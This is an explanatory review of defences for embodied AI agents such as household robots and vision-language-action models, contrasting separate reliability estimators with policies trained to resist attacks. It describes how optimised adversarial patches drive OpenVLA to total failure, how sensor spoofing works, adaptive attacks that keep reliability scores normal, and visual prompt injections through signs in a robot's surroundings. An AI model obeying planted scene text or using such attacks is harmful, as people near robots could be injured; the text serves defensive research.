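# Separating the judgement of input reliability from the choice of action in defences for embodied AI

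## What an embodied agent takes in, and how its inputs can mislead it

An embodied agent is an AI system, such as a household robot, drone or self-driving vehicle, that senses a physical or simulated world and acts in it. In recent designs, a learned model called the policy maps sensor readings and a person's instruction to motions. The policy has no other contact with the world, so anyone who can alter the readings can alter what the agent does. A printed sticker or a sign on a wall may be enough, and a dirty lens can do similar harm without an attacker.

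One family of defences uses a reliability estimator alongside the policy that chooses the agent's actions. The estimator estimates whether the agent should rely on an input, or on some part of it, and the policy considers this estimate when choosing an action. The estimator's output is called the reliability score, and it may be a number, a yes/no verdict or a map over regions of the image. False trust means acting on an input that the agent should have rejected, and false rejection means discarding one that it should have used. The agent's fallback is what it does when it does not rely on its input, such as stopping, slowing, looking again or asking a person.

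### One control cycle

*Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) runs four published policies on a simulated arm with a mobile base, with inputs typical of a household robot. Three cameras, on the left, on the right and at the wrist, each supply a 256 by 256 pixel image. The robot also reports the position of its base, the position of its hand relative to the base, and how far its gripper is open. These measurements of the robot's own joints and motion are called proprioception, and they do not come from the cameras. The instruction, such as "put the mug in the sink", arrives as text. *RoboCasa365* (2026), a large set of simulated household tasks, stores the same kinds of input with every demonstration.

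The policy outputs a short sequence of motions, which roboticists call an action chunk. In the household study, each action in the sequence has 12 numbers, and the simulated robot carries out 20 actions a second. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) gives the general form, in which a policy takes the current image, the instruction and the robot's states over the last K steps, and outputs H future actions. Many policies set K to 1 and also keep no memory of earlier images, so they cannot compare a suspicious frame with the one before it.

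Chunks exist partly because large models are slow. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, lists about 6 outputs a second for OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on one desktop graphics card. The newer π0 needs 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk, but it can drive a robot at up to 50 actions a second because each chunk holds many actions. Chunking also makes small errors compound less. However, a robot that runs a chunk to its end relies throughout on images from the chunk's start. At the household robot's rate, a 16-action chunk, the length used by NVIDIA's GR00T N1, would last 0.8 seconds, so one misleading frame could govern the robot's motion for that long.

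When a robot's arm moves, the wrist camera moves with it, so the robot's own action changes the next images it receives. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of security research on robots, describe this cycle as a chain from the state of the environment to an observation, a plan, an action, a motor command and a new state, which produces the next observation. A robot that errs in one cycle begins the next from the wrong place, possibly one that its training demonstrations never covered, whereas an image classifier's error on one photograph need not affect the next. A sticker that stays in view also affects the robot again at every cycle.

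### One network, or a planner with tools

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot motions. Developers usually build one by taking a model trained on images and text from the web and training it further on robot demonstrations. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA as a function of an image and an instruction only, without proprioceptive inputs such as joint readings. Other designs include them. If the policy does not use joint readings, a defence can still use them as outside evidence.

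In the other common design, a language model does the planning, and ordinary software or a smaller controller carries out the motions. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies agents of this kind. The model receives an image and a request and writes a sequence of tool calls; the paper's household agent has tools such as grab, place, open, close and cook. In hybrid designs, a large model writes a subtask in words or draws a path on the image, and a second model executes it.

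A planner's intermediate steps are easier for a defence to inspect than a VLA's because they are mostly text, which a second component can read and overrule before anything moves. A VLA's intermediate steps are long vectors of numbers, and its first readable output is the motion.

### Five ways for an input to go wrong

Inputs can degrade naturally, without an adversary, when sensors add noise, links drop data or the light changes. Yan and colleagues imitate such faults by overlaying standard noise patterns on the camera image.

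An adversarial patch is a printed or overlaid pattern optimised to make a vision model err. The attacker starts from arbitrary pixels, computes how a small change to each would affect the model's output, adjusts them in the direction that makes the error worse, and repeats. The result often looks like colourful noise. Yan and colleagues try patches that pass for a small object on the table and patches fixed to the robot's own arm.

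Sensor spoofing feeds a false signal to the sensor without altering the objects being sensed. For cameras, *GhostImage* (2020) distinguishes attacks that modify a traffic sign from its own, which direct visible light at the camera. It notes that laser range sensors are easier targets because an attacker can inject laser pulses into them directly. Jamming, which Li, Zheng and colleagues discuss alongside spoofing in *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), can disable a sensor completely.

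Someone with access to training can also plant a hidden trigger, a visual cue that later sets off a behaviour of the attacker's choosing.

Visual injections are text or symbols in the scene that an agent may take as an instruction. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes how a printed notice on a counter, a label on an appliance or a sign on a wall enters the agent's observations once its software recognises the text, without changing the user's instruction. The planner in that study had no text recognition, so the experimenters simulated it by appending the hostile text to the list of observations. The study therefore tested how the language model responded to the text, but not how often a robot's camera would pick it up.

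### Fidelity and authority

"Reliability" covers two questions about these inputs. The first is fidelity, or whether the signal, as the policy interprets it, reflects the scene. The second is authority, or whether the agent should accept any direction from a message in the scene.

A spoofed laser sensor fails on fidelity at the earliest point, because the raw data are false. With a printed patch, the camera accurately records a patterned sheet of paper, but the policy's internal representation of the scene is wrong. A check that the camera works properly would therefore miss the patch, which is why the question needs the words "as the policy interprets it".

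In a visual injection, fidelity may be perfect, in that the sign is there and the model has transcribed its words correctly. Chang and colleagues therefore focus on authority. They point out that an agent cannot simply discard every message, because the words TURN RIGHT can direct a vehicle round a roadblock or over a cliff. Joint readings or a second camera can help to establish whether an object is where the image puts it, but not whether the person who put up a sign was entitled to do so. An estimator built to judge either fidelity or authority may thus be useless for judging the other, and a claim that a defence "assesses reliability" is unclear unless it specifies which one the defence assesses.

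### The patch attack that prompted defences

Most of the evidence on attacks against VLAs comes from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its four usual suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, vary the layout, the objects, the goal and the length of the task. Each suite has 10 tasks, and a common protocol runs every task 50 times. The task success rate is the share of runs in which the robot completes the task before a time limit, and the failure rate is the share in which it doesn't. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the attacker achieves their aim. That aim may be any failure or one particular wrong action, so attack success rates from different papers often measure different things.

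Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, report attacks that reduce task success by up to 100%. Yan and colleagues describe the work as the first systematic analysis of how robust VLAs are. The attacks targeted OpenVLA, whose actions have seven parts: three for shifting the hand, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing the gripper. OpenVLA divides the range of each movement into 256 steps and picks one, as a classifier picks a label. An attack that only forces a wrong choice may move it to a neighbouring step, which hardly changes the motion. Wang, Han and colleagues therefore optimised their strongest patch to push each targeted part of the action towards the far end of its range.

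Without any attack, the OpenVLA versions for the four suites failed in 23.5% of runs on average. A patch of random noise raised that to 28.3%, and the optimised patch raised it to 100%. The noise patch serves as a control, showing that covering part of the picture does little damage and that the optimised pattern causes nearly all of the extra failures. The attackers computed the optimised patch on the version for the Long suite, but it also defeated the versions for the other three, as did a patch computed from real photographs and the general OpenVLA model.

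In 100 trials across three tasks on a physical arm, the attack succeeded just over 43% of the time. This is far below the success rate in simulation, but still alarming for a machine that works near people. In simulation, the experimenters chose where to paste the patch in each suite so that it didn't hide the robot or the objects. A real attacker has to cope with changing angles and light.

A second team, Wang, Xu and Li (2026), has since obtained the same result in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. They optimised the patch on the Spatial suite alone, and OpenVLA then completed no tasks in any of the four suites, compared with 53% to 78% without the patch. The attack depends on OpenVLA's division of movements into steps, so it does not apply directly to π0, whose output is continuous. Two other patch attacks that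 bring OpenVLA to zero barely affect π0 in some suites, and under one of them it still completes 97% of the Object tasks. A third, built to suppress the model's representation of the robot, cuts π0 from 95% to 12% on Spatial. The "up to 100%" figure therefore applies to one widely used open model, but the weakness extends beyond that model to a degree that depends on the attack and the policy.

High scores in tests without an attacker are weak evidence that a VLA is reliable. Recent VLAs reach 97% to 98.6% on LIBERO, but Kadam and Parsa cite two follow-up benchmarks in which modest changes sharply reduce success. Moving objects slightly from their training positions cut the success of OpenVLA and π0 from above 90% to zero, and changing the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%. The images in those tests were accurate and untampered, so an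 estimator that checks only for tampering would not have flagged them.

### Writing the split down

Let *x* stand for everything the policy receives in one cycle (images, instruction and, where the design uses it, proprioception) and *a* for the action chunk. The undivided design is

*a* = π(*x*).

Any judgement about whether to rely on *x* happens somewhere inside π, if it happens at all. The separated design has two steps:

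*r* = g(*x*, *c*), *a* = π(*x*, *r*).

Here *g* is the reliability estimator, *r* is the reliability score, and *c* is any extra evidence that *g* may use. The second π includes whatever rule turns the score into behaviour, even one as simple as "stop if *r* falls below a threshold".

The formula leaves open how separate g really is. Published defences differ a good deal in this respect, and four degrees cover most of them, from the most separate to the least:

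- With separate evidence, g is its own module and *c* comes from a source other than the input under suspicion. Wang, Xu and Li compute from the joint readings where the arm should appear in the image and compare that with where the policy's visual features place it. Even this is a mixed case, because one half of the comparison comes from inside the policy.
- With a separate call, the same model runs again under a different prompt. The pipeline of Chang and colleagues has one call to extract the messages in a scene, another to judge them and a third to plan. The three calls can share a single set of weights, and any blind spots that come with them.
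- With an internal score, g reads the policy's own intermediate values. Deep kNN, for instance, measures how far an input's features lie from those of familiar inputs, and ARMOR looks for abnormal concentrations of attention.
- With an output score, g looks only at what the policy produces. Feature Squeezing compares the predictions for an image with those for simplified copies of it, and CertVLA masks parts of the image in turn and checks whether the resulting actions agree.

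To compare such different scores, researchers mostly use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the estimator rates a randomly chosen attacked input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the estimator does no better than chance. Wang, Xu and Li compute it from 280 clean and 280 attacked frames per suite. In their tests on OpenVLA, Feature Squeezing averages 0.921 against the patch that pushes actions to their extremes, and 0.533 against an attack that adds a natural-looking second robot arm to the picture. An estimator's AUROC therefore depends on the attack. It also averages over all possible alarm thresholds, so it does not measure how often a deployed robot would stop unnecessarily.

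Two stricter tests of a defence are adaptive attacks and certificates. An attacker designs an adaptive attack with knowledge of the defence, for example by optimising a patch to mislead the policy while keeping the reliability score normal. A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds for every attack within a stated limit, such as every patch up to a given size.

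## Why separate the two judgements, and the case for one trained policy

Splitting *a* = π(*x*) into a reliability judgement, *r* = g(*x*, *c*), and a choice of action, *a* = π(*x*, *r*), means the designer has a second component to build, test and run. Several practical arguments favour the split, and control theorists proved decades ago that a similar split does not reduce performance in one class of problems. The main objection is that a single policy, trained well enough, could do whatever the two components do together.

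### Practical arguments for a separate estimator

A policy can use only the kinds of input its developers trained it on, whereas an estimator can use others, such as joint readings that the policy does not use. This is probably the best reason to add an estimator. But it is a reason to use more evidence rather than to separate the two judgements, since developers who can retrain the policy could give it the joint readings instead.

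A separate estimator is also easier to test. An estimator is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 90% of the inputs it rates as 90% likely to be sound are sound. Checking this requires labelled inputs but no robot. Wang, Xu and Li needed only still frames to score estimators on LIBERO, whereas measuring a policy's success takes hundreds of complete runs. However, a calibration result holds only for the mixture of inputs in the test, and an attacker can choose a different mixture.

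Good scores for one component also don't show how the whole robot will behave. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that information and assumptions can get lost between components. They want each perception component to provide its supporting evidence, an uncertainty estimate and the conditions under which its output should hold, and to return "unknown" when those conditions fail. The paper is a research agenda and does not measure how much such interfaces would help.

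A robot's owner can add an estimator without retraining the policy, and retraining may not be an option. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, point out that closed models, and models that customers reach only over the internet, may expose neither their weights nor any way to train them. But a policy trained without reliability scores can't interpret them, so the owner must attach a hand-written rule to the score, such as "stop" or "blank out this part of the image". A subtler response, such as relying more on the wrist camera while the front camera is in doubt, probably requires training the policy.

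Finally, a separate score helps engineers find the cause of a failure. Suppose a robot knocks over a glass and its log shows a low reliability score just before. The estimator worked, and the rule that turned the score into behaviour is at fault. If the score was high and the image contained a patch, the estimator missed it. If the score was high and the image was sound, the policy is the likely cause. Chang and colleagues could likewise remove one component of their pipeline at a time and measure the effect. Liu and colleagues expect this kind of diagnosis to be difficult with a VLA. A separate score doesn't always identify the cause, since small errors in the estimator and the policy can cause an accident only in combination.

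### What control theory proves

The theoretical model for the split is the separation principle of linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. Let *s* be the true state of a machine, for example its position and speed, which the controller can't see directly. In each step the state changes linearly and the sensors return a linear, noisy reading:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = A*s*ₜ + B*a*ₜ + noise, *x*ₜ = C*s*ₜ + noise.

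Both noises are Gaussian, meaning they follow the bell curve. The penalties are quadratic, so doubling a deviation from the target, or the effort spent correcting it, quadruples its penalty. The controller's objective is to minimise the expected total penalty.

The best controller has two parts. The first, a Kalman filter, computes ŝ, the expected state given all readings so far. It predicts the next state, then corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference between it and the new reading. The fraction is smaller for noisier sensors. The second part uses ŝ as if it were the true state and sets *a* = Kŝ, where K is the matrix that would be optimal if the controller could see the state perfectly. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that an engineer can therefore design K as if the state were visible, design the filter from the sensor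 and noise models, and combine the two.

To see why nothing is lost, write the expected cost as a sum of three terms, leaving out some weights:

cost = J₀ + E Σ ‖*a*ₜ − Kŝₜ‖² + E Σ ‖K(*s*ₜ − ŝₜ)‖².

J₀ would remain even if the machine had perfect sight. The middle term is zero when the controller chooses *a* = Kŝ. The last term comes from the estimation error. The controller can't reduce it, because the filter includes the action in its prediction. B*a* moves the real state and the predicted state by the same amount, so it cancels from their difference.

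In *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, Georgiou and Lindquist (2011) write that a common mistake in the early literature was to assume without proof that the control cancels out of the error. In continuous time, the proof must first rule out the possibility that a nonlinear controller extracts more information from the readings than a linear one could. The usual discrete-time version does not have this difficulty.

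LQG control supports separating estimation from control, but only loosely supports a separate reliability score. The filter weights each sensor reading using a noise model that the engineer supplied beforehand, and it passes the controller only the resulting state estimate, not the weight. An adversarial patch optimised against the policy doesn't behave like Gaussian noise of known size, so the separation theorem doesn't cover it.

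### Actions that change what the agent learns

In LQG control, actions do not affect how accurate the next estimate is. They can for a robot with a camera on its wrist, since moving the arm may reveal what is behind a box. A controller that treats its estimate as true would never move the arm just to get a better view.

A more general result covers this case. In a partially observed decision problem, the agent receives readings that only hint at the state, and its actions may affect both the state and the later readings. Its belief state is the probability of every possible state, given all past readings and actions:

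bₜ(*s*) = P(*s*ₜ = *s* | everything observed and done so far).

The belief contains everything in the history that bears on the best next action. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) states this as a separation principle. One function turns the history into the belief, another turns the belief into an action, and together they perform as well as any rule that uses the raw history.

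The belief must be the whole probability distribution, because the best action can change while the best guess stays the same. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for grasping a mug and 0 for grasping at the wrong place, and that a second look subtracts 0.1 from the reward but shows for certain where the mug is. If the robot gives the left-hand position a probability of 0.7, its expected reward is 0.7 for grasping at once and 0.9 for looking first, so it should look first. If the probability is 0.95, the best guess is still the left-hand position, but the robot should grasp at once, because its expected reward is 0.95 for grasping and still 0.9 for looking first.

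So the theory justifies giving estimation and action to different components, provided the estimator passes on a full distribution. The defences in this family mostly pass on far less, often a single number. Computing a true belief would also require memory, which many VLAs lack, and a model of how every reading arises, including those an attacker has forged.

### When two components hold different information

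The belief-state result also assumes that later decisions can use all the information that earlier ones used. Hans Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample shows how much this assumption matters. A starting state *s*₀ is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and two controllers try to bring it back to zero. The first controller sees *s*₀ exactly but incurs a penalty of *k*² times the square of any change it makes. The second acts afterwards without penalty but sees only a noisy reading of the state the first one left. Any deviation remaining at the end adds a penalty equal to its square.

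Witsenhausen proved that linear rules are not optimal here, even though the system is linear, the noise Gaussian and the cost quadratic, as in LQG control, where linear rules are optimal. *Joint Communication and Control* (2024) describes the two-point strategy, in which the first controller moves the state to one of two well-separated values, depending on the sign of *s*₀. The other controller can then easily tell which value it is and cancel it. The first controller's move therefore both changes the state and sends a message about it.

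In the usual test case, the starting state has a standard deviation of 5, the reading noise has a standard deviation of 1, and *k*² is 0.04. The best linear rules give a total loss of 0.96, while moving the state to +5 or −5 gives about 0.40, almost all of it from effort. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, study two variants, one with bounded noise and one with an adversary in place of chance, and show that rules of this kind can beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor.

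The split in information causes all of this. Zhu and Başar (2026) show in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* that if the later controller also receives what the earlier one saw, it can work out the state exactly and cancel it, and the total cost falls to zero. Without that shared information, nobody has found a formula for the best pair of rules, even with only two controllers.

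Some defended robots have a similar structure. For example, an estimator might use the front camera and a policy the wrist camera, with one score passing between them. The best joint behaviour might be for the policy to hold the arm where the front camera can see it, even though this takes longer, so that the estimator has something to check. A team that optimises each component alone would miss this. Witsenhausen's problem is far too simple to predict how much a real robot would lose, but it shows that two components with different information can each be optimal on their own terms without being optimal together.

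### A checked controller beside an unchecked one

The Simplex architecture is the engineering precedent for adding a small, trustworthy component to a powerful one that nobody can fully verify. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lists its three parts. A high-performance controller normally drives the machine. A high-assurance controller keeps the machine stable and safe, perhaps slowly or clumsily. A decision module monitors the machine's state and the high-performance controller's proposed actions, and switches to the high-assurance controller if those actions could lead to danger.

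Engineers then have to verify only the backup and the switch. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) says the unverified controller may be a neural network, complex software or a human pilot. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge, because it has to clearly separate safe states from unsafe ones. Its switch computes all the places a vehicle could reach in the near future. The backup takes over if any of them overlap with an obstacle or with the places another vehicle could reach.

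Later versions relax the original design. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note that the traditional backup never gives up control once it has taken over. Their version hands control back to the neural controller and retrains it based on its mistakes. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check the backup's proposals as the system runs instead of requiring the backup to be verified in advance. In one of their case studies, neural networks that occasionally issue unsafe commands still provably keep groups of simulated F-16 aircraft from colliding.

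Zheng and colleagues include a Simplex layer in their plan for robots that run on large models. The large model provides the robot's capabilities, and a simpler, verified component can intervene.

However, Simplex mainly addresses a different problem from reliability estimation. Its decision module checks whether an action is dangerous in a given state, and the proofs assume that the state is correct. If a patch makes the vision system place an obstacle two metres to the left of its true position, the module will approve an action that causes a collision. Liu and colleagues warn that even a perfectly implemented checker can give an illusion of safety if its information about the world is falsified. A robot that relies on cameras therefore needs some way to check the state before the guarantee is meaningful.

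### What a score computed from *x* can add

Now for the objection. Suppose the estimator has no extra evidence, so that *r* = g(*x*). Then for any separated design, define a single policy

π′(*x*) = π(*x*, g(*x*)).

A single policy can receive the same input and take the same actions as the separated design, so the separated design can't do better than the best single policy. The reliability score *r* is computed from the input *x*, so with unlimited computation on *x*, the score adds no information about the state of the world *s*, and P(*s* | *x*, *r*) = P(*s* | *x*). An ideal policy would already discount a patch by exactly the right amount. The argument also covers estimators that use random masks or noise, as long as the randomness is independent of the scene.

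A separate estimator can therefore improve performance only where one of the argument's assumptions fails.

If g also receives extra evidence *c*, the single policy π′(*x*) can no longer reproduce the pair's behaviour. A single policy π′(*x*, *c*) still could, so the benefit comes from the evidence, and separation is only one way to use it.

**The two judgements can be learned from different data.** Developers train VLAs to copy demonstrations, which don't normally include adversarial patches, so this training doesn't reward a policy for coping with them. An estimator can learn from pairs of clean and attacked images, which are easy to produce because they need no record of the right motion. But the same pairs can improve the policy too, as the rival approach shows.

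In practice, training falls well short of the ideal policy. Some useful calculations are easy to write down but hard to learn from examples. For instance, a programmer can supply the geometric formula that computes, from the joint angles, where a robot's arm should appear in a camera image. A network would have to approximate that formula from data and might not succeed.

One reason to separate the two judgements is that their errors may be independent. Suppose an attack misleads the policy in 10% of cases and slips past the estimator in 10% of cases. Both errors occur together in 1% of cases if they are independent, but in 10% if they always coincide, in which case the estimator adds no protection. This benefit also depends on limited training, since an ideal policy makes no mistakes that another function of *x* could correct. Liu and colleagues caution that a judge may share the planner's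 weaknesses if both use the same model, style of prompt or description of the world. The common claim that an attacker must fool two parts also depends on independent errors.

The arguments from auditing and diagnosis still hold despite the objection, because they concern what people can find out about a robot, not how well it could perform. Someone deciding whether to let a robot into a hospital can't see whether its policy is close to ideal, so a separate reliability score that they can test may be worth having even if it doesn't improve average performance.

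### Why the estimator may need to consider the action

A separate estimator has a further weakness, in that the seriousness of a wrong input depends on what the agent is about to do. Let *p* be the probability that an input is false, *F* the cost of acting on a false input and *D* the cost of discarding a good one. Acting is worthwhile when *pF* < (1 − *p*)*D*, or

*p* < *D* / (*F* + *D*).

For wiping a table, false trust and false rejection may be equally bad, so the robot should act as long as *p* is below 0.5. For pouring boiling water near a person, false trust may be 99 times as bad as false rejection, which lowers the limit to 0.01. An input with *p* = 0.1 is therefore good enough for wiping but much too doubtful for pouring. An estimator that returns only "reliable" or "unreliable" at one fixed threshold will get one of these wrong. If it returns *p* itself, a later rule can apply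 the right threshold for each task.

A single probability for the whole input doesn't show which part is false, which matters because a wrong colour spoils a sorting task but hardly affects a grasp. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested seven published navigation agents in simulated buildings with faulty camera images, depth readings and instructions. Random noise in the depth readings cut the success rate of VLFM, an agent that looks for a named object, from 50% to 0%, and that of L3MVN from 50% to 2%. But WMNav fell only from 55% to 49%, and ETPNav, which follows written directions, from 56% to 53% on one of its two datasets. An estimator that inspected only the depth image would have given all four agents the same warning, though two of them could largely have ignored it.

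Jiang and colleagues explain the differences by how each agent uses depth. WMNav reasons about colour images and uses depth only to locate things. This can't be the full explanation, because ETPNav chooses its waypoints from depth alone and still lost only three points to the noise. VLFM also shows that separation in general has limits. It keeps its geometric map apart from the model that interprets the scene, and it handled damaged colour images best of the seven agents, retaining 94% of its normal success, but the separation didn't help when the map's own input was faulty.

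A designer could give the estimator the task or the proposed action as an extra input. This solves the problem in principle, but the estimator then has to learn something about how the policy behaves and is harder to reuse with a different policy.

### Training the policy to withstand attacks

The rival approach takes the objection at its word and trains a single policy, or part of one, on bad inputs. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, change only the visual encoder, the part of a VLA that turns an image into vectors of numbers. Let E₀ be the original encoder, E the new one and *v* a clean image. Training minimises

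½‖E(*v*) − E₀(*v*)‖² + ½‖E(*v* with patch) − E₀(*v*)‖².

The left half keeps the encoder's output on clean images where it was. The right half pulls its output on a patched image towards the original encoder's output for the same image without the patch. The team keeps generating new patches during training and restarts from random pixels every 1,000 steps, so that the encoder doesn't adapt to just one pattern. The rest of the VLA is unchanged, which weakens the claim that developers need a separate estimator to avoid retraining the policy. They still need access to the encoder's weights.

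On OpenVLA, the team's own patch made every run fail before the encoder was tuned. After tuning, the failure rate under that patch averaged 66% over the four LIBERO suites, from 39% on Spatial to 91% on Long. Without a patch, tuning raised the failure rate by only about 1.5 percentage points. With patches of random noise, tuning cut the failure rate from 47% to 27%, about the same as with no patch. Tuning also gave partial protection against attacks that the training had not included. Under the patch of Wang, Han and colleagues that pushes actions to their extremes, the failure rate fell from 97% to 78%.

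So the method removed about a third of the failures under the attack it trained on, with very little downside. Xu and colleagues do not say in their main text whether they computed new patches against the tuned encoder. An attacker with the encoder's weights would certainly do so, in which case 66% may be optimistic. They also tested the defence only on OpenVLA, the weakest of their three models, although their attack raised π0's failure rate by 31 points too.

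In *Phantom Menace* (AAAI 2026), Lu, Chen and colleagues train the whole policy to withstand interference with the sensors. They simulate six attacks on cameras, including lasers that blind the sensor, electromagnetic signals that cut and misalign the picture, and ultrasound that causes image stabilisation to blur the picture. After ordinary training, they train four VLAs further on data in which 30% of the examples are attacked, with the kind and strength of attack chosen at random.

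The results vary widely by attack. Under medium-strength ultrasound blur, OpenVLA's average success rate rose from almost zero to 44%, and the rate for OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant with a second camera, rose from 68% to 97%. Against the electromagnetic attack that cuts the picture, OpenVLA improved only from 4% to 16%, and it still completed none of the Long tasks. The team reports that performance under medium-strength attacks improved in every case, but OpenVLA got slightly worse on the Long tasks when the attacker projected light into the camera. The team puts the loss on clean inputs at about 3%. The success rates it reports for the four models and four suites imply an average loss of 1.4 points, and the largest drop was nearly 8 points, for π0 on Long.

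These numbers come with two caveats. The defended models faced the same six kinds of attack in testing as in training, so the study doesn't show how they would handle a new kind. The defence was also tested only in simulation, and the undefended models did much worse under attack on a real arm. In simulation, π0 completed at least about 45% of the tasks in every suite, even under the strongest version of the picture-cutting attack. On the real arm, it succeeded in all ten trials without an attack and failed in all ten under attack. The physical task and the training data were different, and ten trials is few, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

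Jiang and colleagues compare four strategies for making navigation agents sturdier. Three of them alter the policy, and the team tested these on ETPNav:

- Data augmentation adds damaged colour and depth images to training, changing the fault either at every frame or once per episode.
- Teacher-student distillation trains one policy on damaged images, then trains another to match its actions and internal features.
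- Adapters are small trainable layers that the team inserts into the frozen image encoders.

The table shows how much of its normal success ETPNav retained, on average, under eight faults in the colour images and four in the depth readings.

| Strategy | Colour faults | Depth faults |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, new fault every frame | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Augmentation, one fault per episode | 0.92 | 0.72 |
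| The same, with more of the most harmful faults | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| One fault per episode, with more severe faults | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Teacher-student distillation | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adapters | 0.33 | 0.89 |

Without any of these, ETPNav retained 0.62 under depth faults. Distillation is the best all-round choice. Adapters are best for depth but very poor for colour, where success fell from roughly 65% on clean inputs to around 15% under blur or poor focus. The team attributes this to a mismatch between the adapters and the encoder for colour images. The drop is unusually large for a defence that trains only a few per cent of the weights, and it shows that robustness in one channel may not predict robustness in another.

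The adapter strategy also has its own reliability estimator. It computes a weight for each camera view from the size of the view's features relative to the average over the whole panorama, and discounts views that stand out. The strategy could reasonably be called either a single trained policy or a separated judgement with an internal score.

The remaining strategy explicitly separates the two judgements. A language model rewrites the instruction once, before the robot sets off, to remove hostile text and unfamiliar phrasing. A version of LLaMA 3.2 trained for this task raised the share of success that three agents retained under damaged instructions by 0.14, 0.20 and 0.32. OpenAI's o3, a general model used with prompting alone, raised it by 0.03, 0.08 and 0.20. These gains are for damaged instructions and those in the table are for damaged images, so comparing them doesn't show whether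 training or separation works better on the same problem. The image faults also imitate natural failures and were not optimised by an attacker.

A policy trained to withstand a patch gives no sign that the patch is there. Xu and colleagues train the encoder to produce the same output with and without the patch. This is ideal while the defence works, but when it fails, as it still does in most runs, the robot carries on and no one gets a warning. An estimator that detects the patch can at least trigger a fallback. A developer with access to the weights could use both approaches.

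### Where published defences intervene

Liu and colleagues counted 61 defences for robots and other embodied agents that run on large models, published up to 15 August 2026, and recorded which part or parts of the system each one covers. Of the 61, 46 address the action interface, where the model's output becomes an action, code or a tool call. Only 20 address sensors and perception, 8 address the agent's record of the state of the world, and 5 address objects and text in the surroundings, where visual injections enter. By contrast, of 58 attack studies, 29 involve perception and 29 involve the action interface.

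Designers have good reason to prefer checking a robot's actions. Such a check can catch a dangerous motion whatever caused it, and it doesn't require access to the model. But a motion can be harmless in itself and still be wrong. If an adversarial patch leads a robot to put someone's tablets in the wrong drawer, the arm stays within its limits on speed, force and distance. Only a check on the input, or on the agent's understanding of the scene, has much chance of catching that error.

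A defence that covers perception may harden the encoder without producing a reliability score, so the survey may well include fewer than 20 true reliability estimators. Liu and colleagues also stress that the number of papers on a weakness reflects how much attention researchers pay to it, and partly how easy it is to measure, not how often it causes trouble in practice.

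## Language-model pipelines that observe, judge and then act

The pipeline that Chang and colleagues published in April 2026 is one of the few defences that deal with text in an agent's surroundings. It divides the work between an observer, a judge and an executor, each a call to a model that reads both images and text. The design suits planners that write tool calls, not VLAs.

### Why obeying or ignoring every sign fails

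A car can't safely obey every sign or ignore every sign. The TURN RIGHT sign could be a vandal's and lead over a cliff, or it could be directing traffic around roadworks.

Chang and colleagues call an agent "fail-open" if it follows misleading signs (false trust) and "fail-closed" if it ignores useful ones (false rejection). Security engineers usually use these terms to describe what a system does when it breaks down, and "closed" means the cautious result, as when a lock stays locked after the power goes off. In Chang and colleagues' usage, a car that drives past a ROAD CLOSED sign has failed closed, although most engineers would use that term for a car that stops.

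The words on a sign aren't enough to show whether it is misleading. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a study of models that guard web agents against hostile text in screenshots, labels each pair of instruction and image rather than each image, because the same words can conflict with one request and fit another. But a sign that conflicts with a request isn't necessarily misleading. For example, a robot asked to pick up a painted object should heed a wet-paint notice, even though the notice conflicts with the request.

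Liu and colleagues recommend that every piece of information should reach the planner with a record of its source, its authority, its freshness and the actions it may influence. A photograph of a sign has no such record, so Chang and colleagues' judge can only estimate the sign's authority from its wording and context.

### The three calls

The observer receives the image and lists every message in it that might matter, including written instructions, watermarks and symbols. It does not try to tell attacks from legitimate messages.

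The judge receives this list and the user's instruction. Its prompt also contains rules for the setting, such as rules about copyright in photo editing or physical hazards around a robot. The judge labels the message "helpful" if it is a legitimate restriction that should override the user, and "misleading" if it is an attempt to divert the task or trigger tools the user didn't authorise.

The executor writes the plan from a prompt that depends on the verdict. If the verdict is "helpful", the prompt leaves out the user's instruction and the executor acts on the message alone. If the verdict is "misleading", the prompt includes an instruction to disregard the message and do what the user asked.

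In one of the team's demonstrations, a user asked a small robot arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, unaware of a handwritten note that read "The paint is not dry, do not touch!" An undefended agent running on GPT-4o ignored the note and planned to move the rabbit. In the defended version, the observer copied out the note. The judge compared it with the request, found a safety restriction that applied to the task, and returned "helpful". The executor then followed the note instead of the request and warned the user.

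Let *u* be the user's instruction, *m* the observer's transcript and *r* the verdict. The instruction *i* that the executor follows is

*i* = *m* if *r* = helpful, and *i* = *u* if *r* = misleading.
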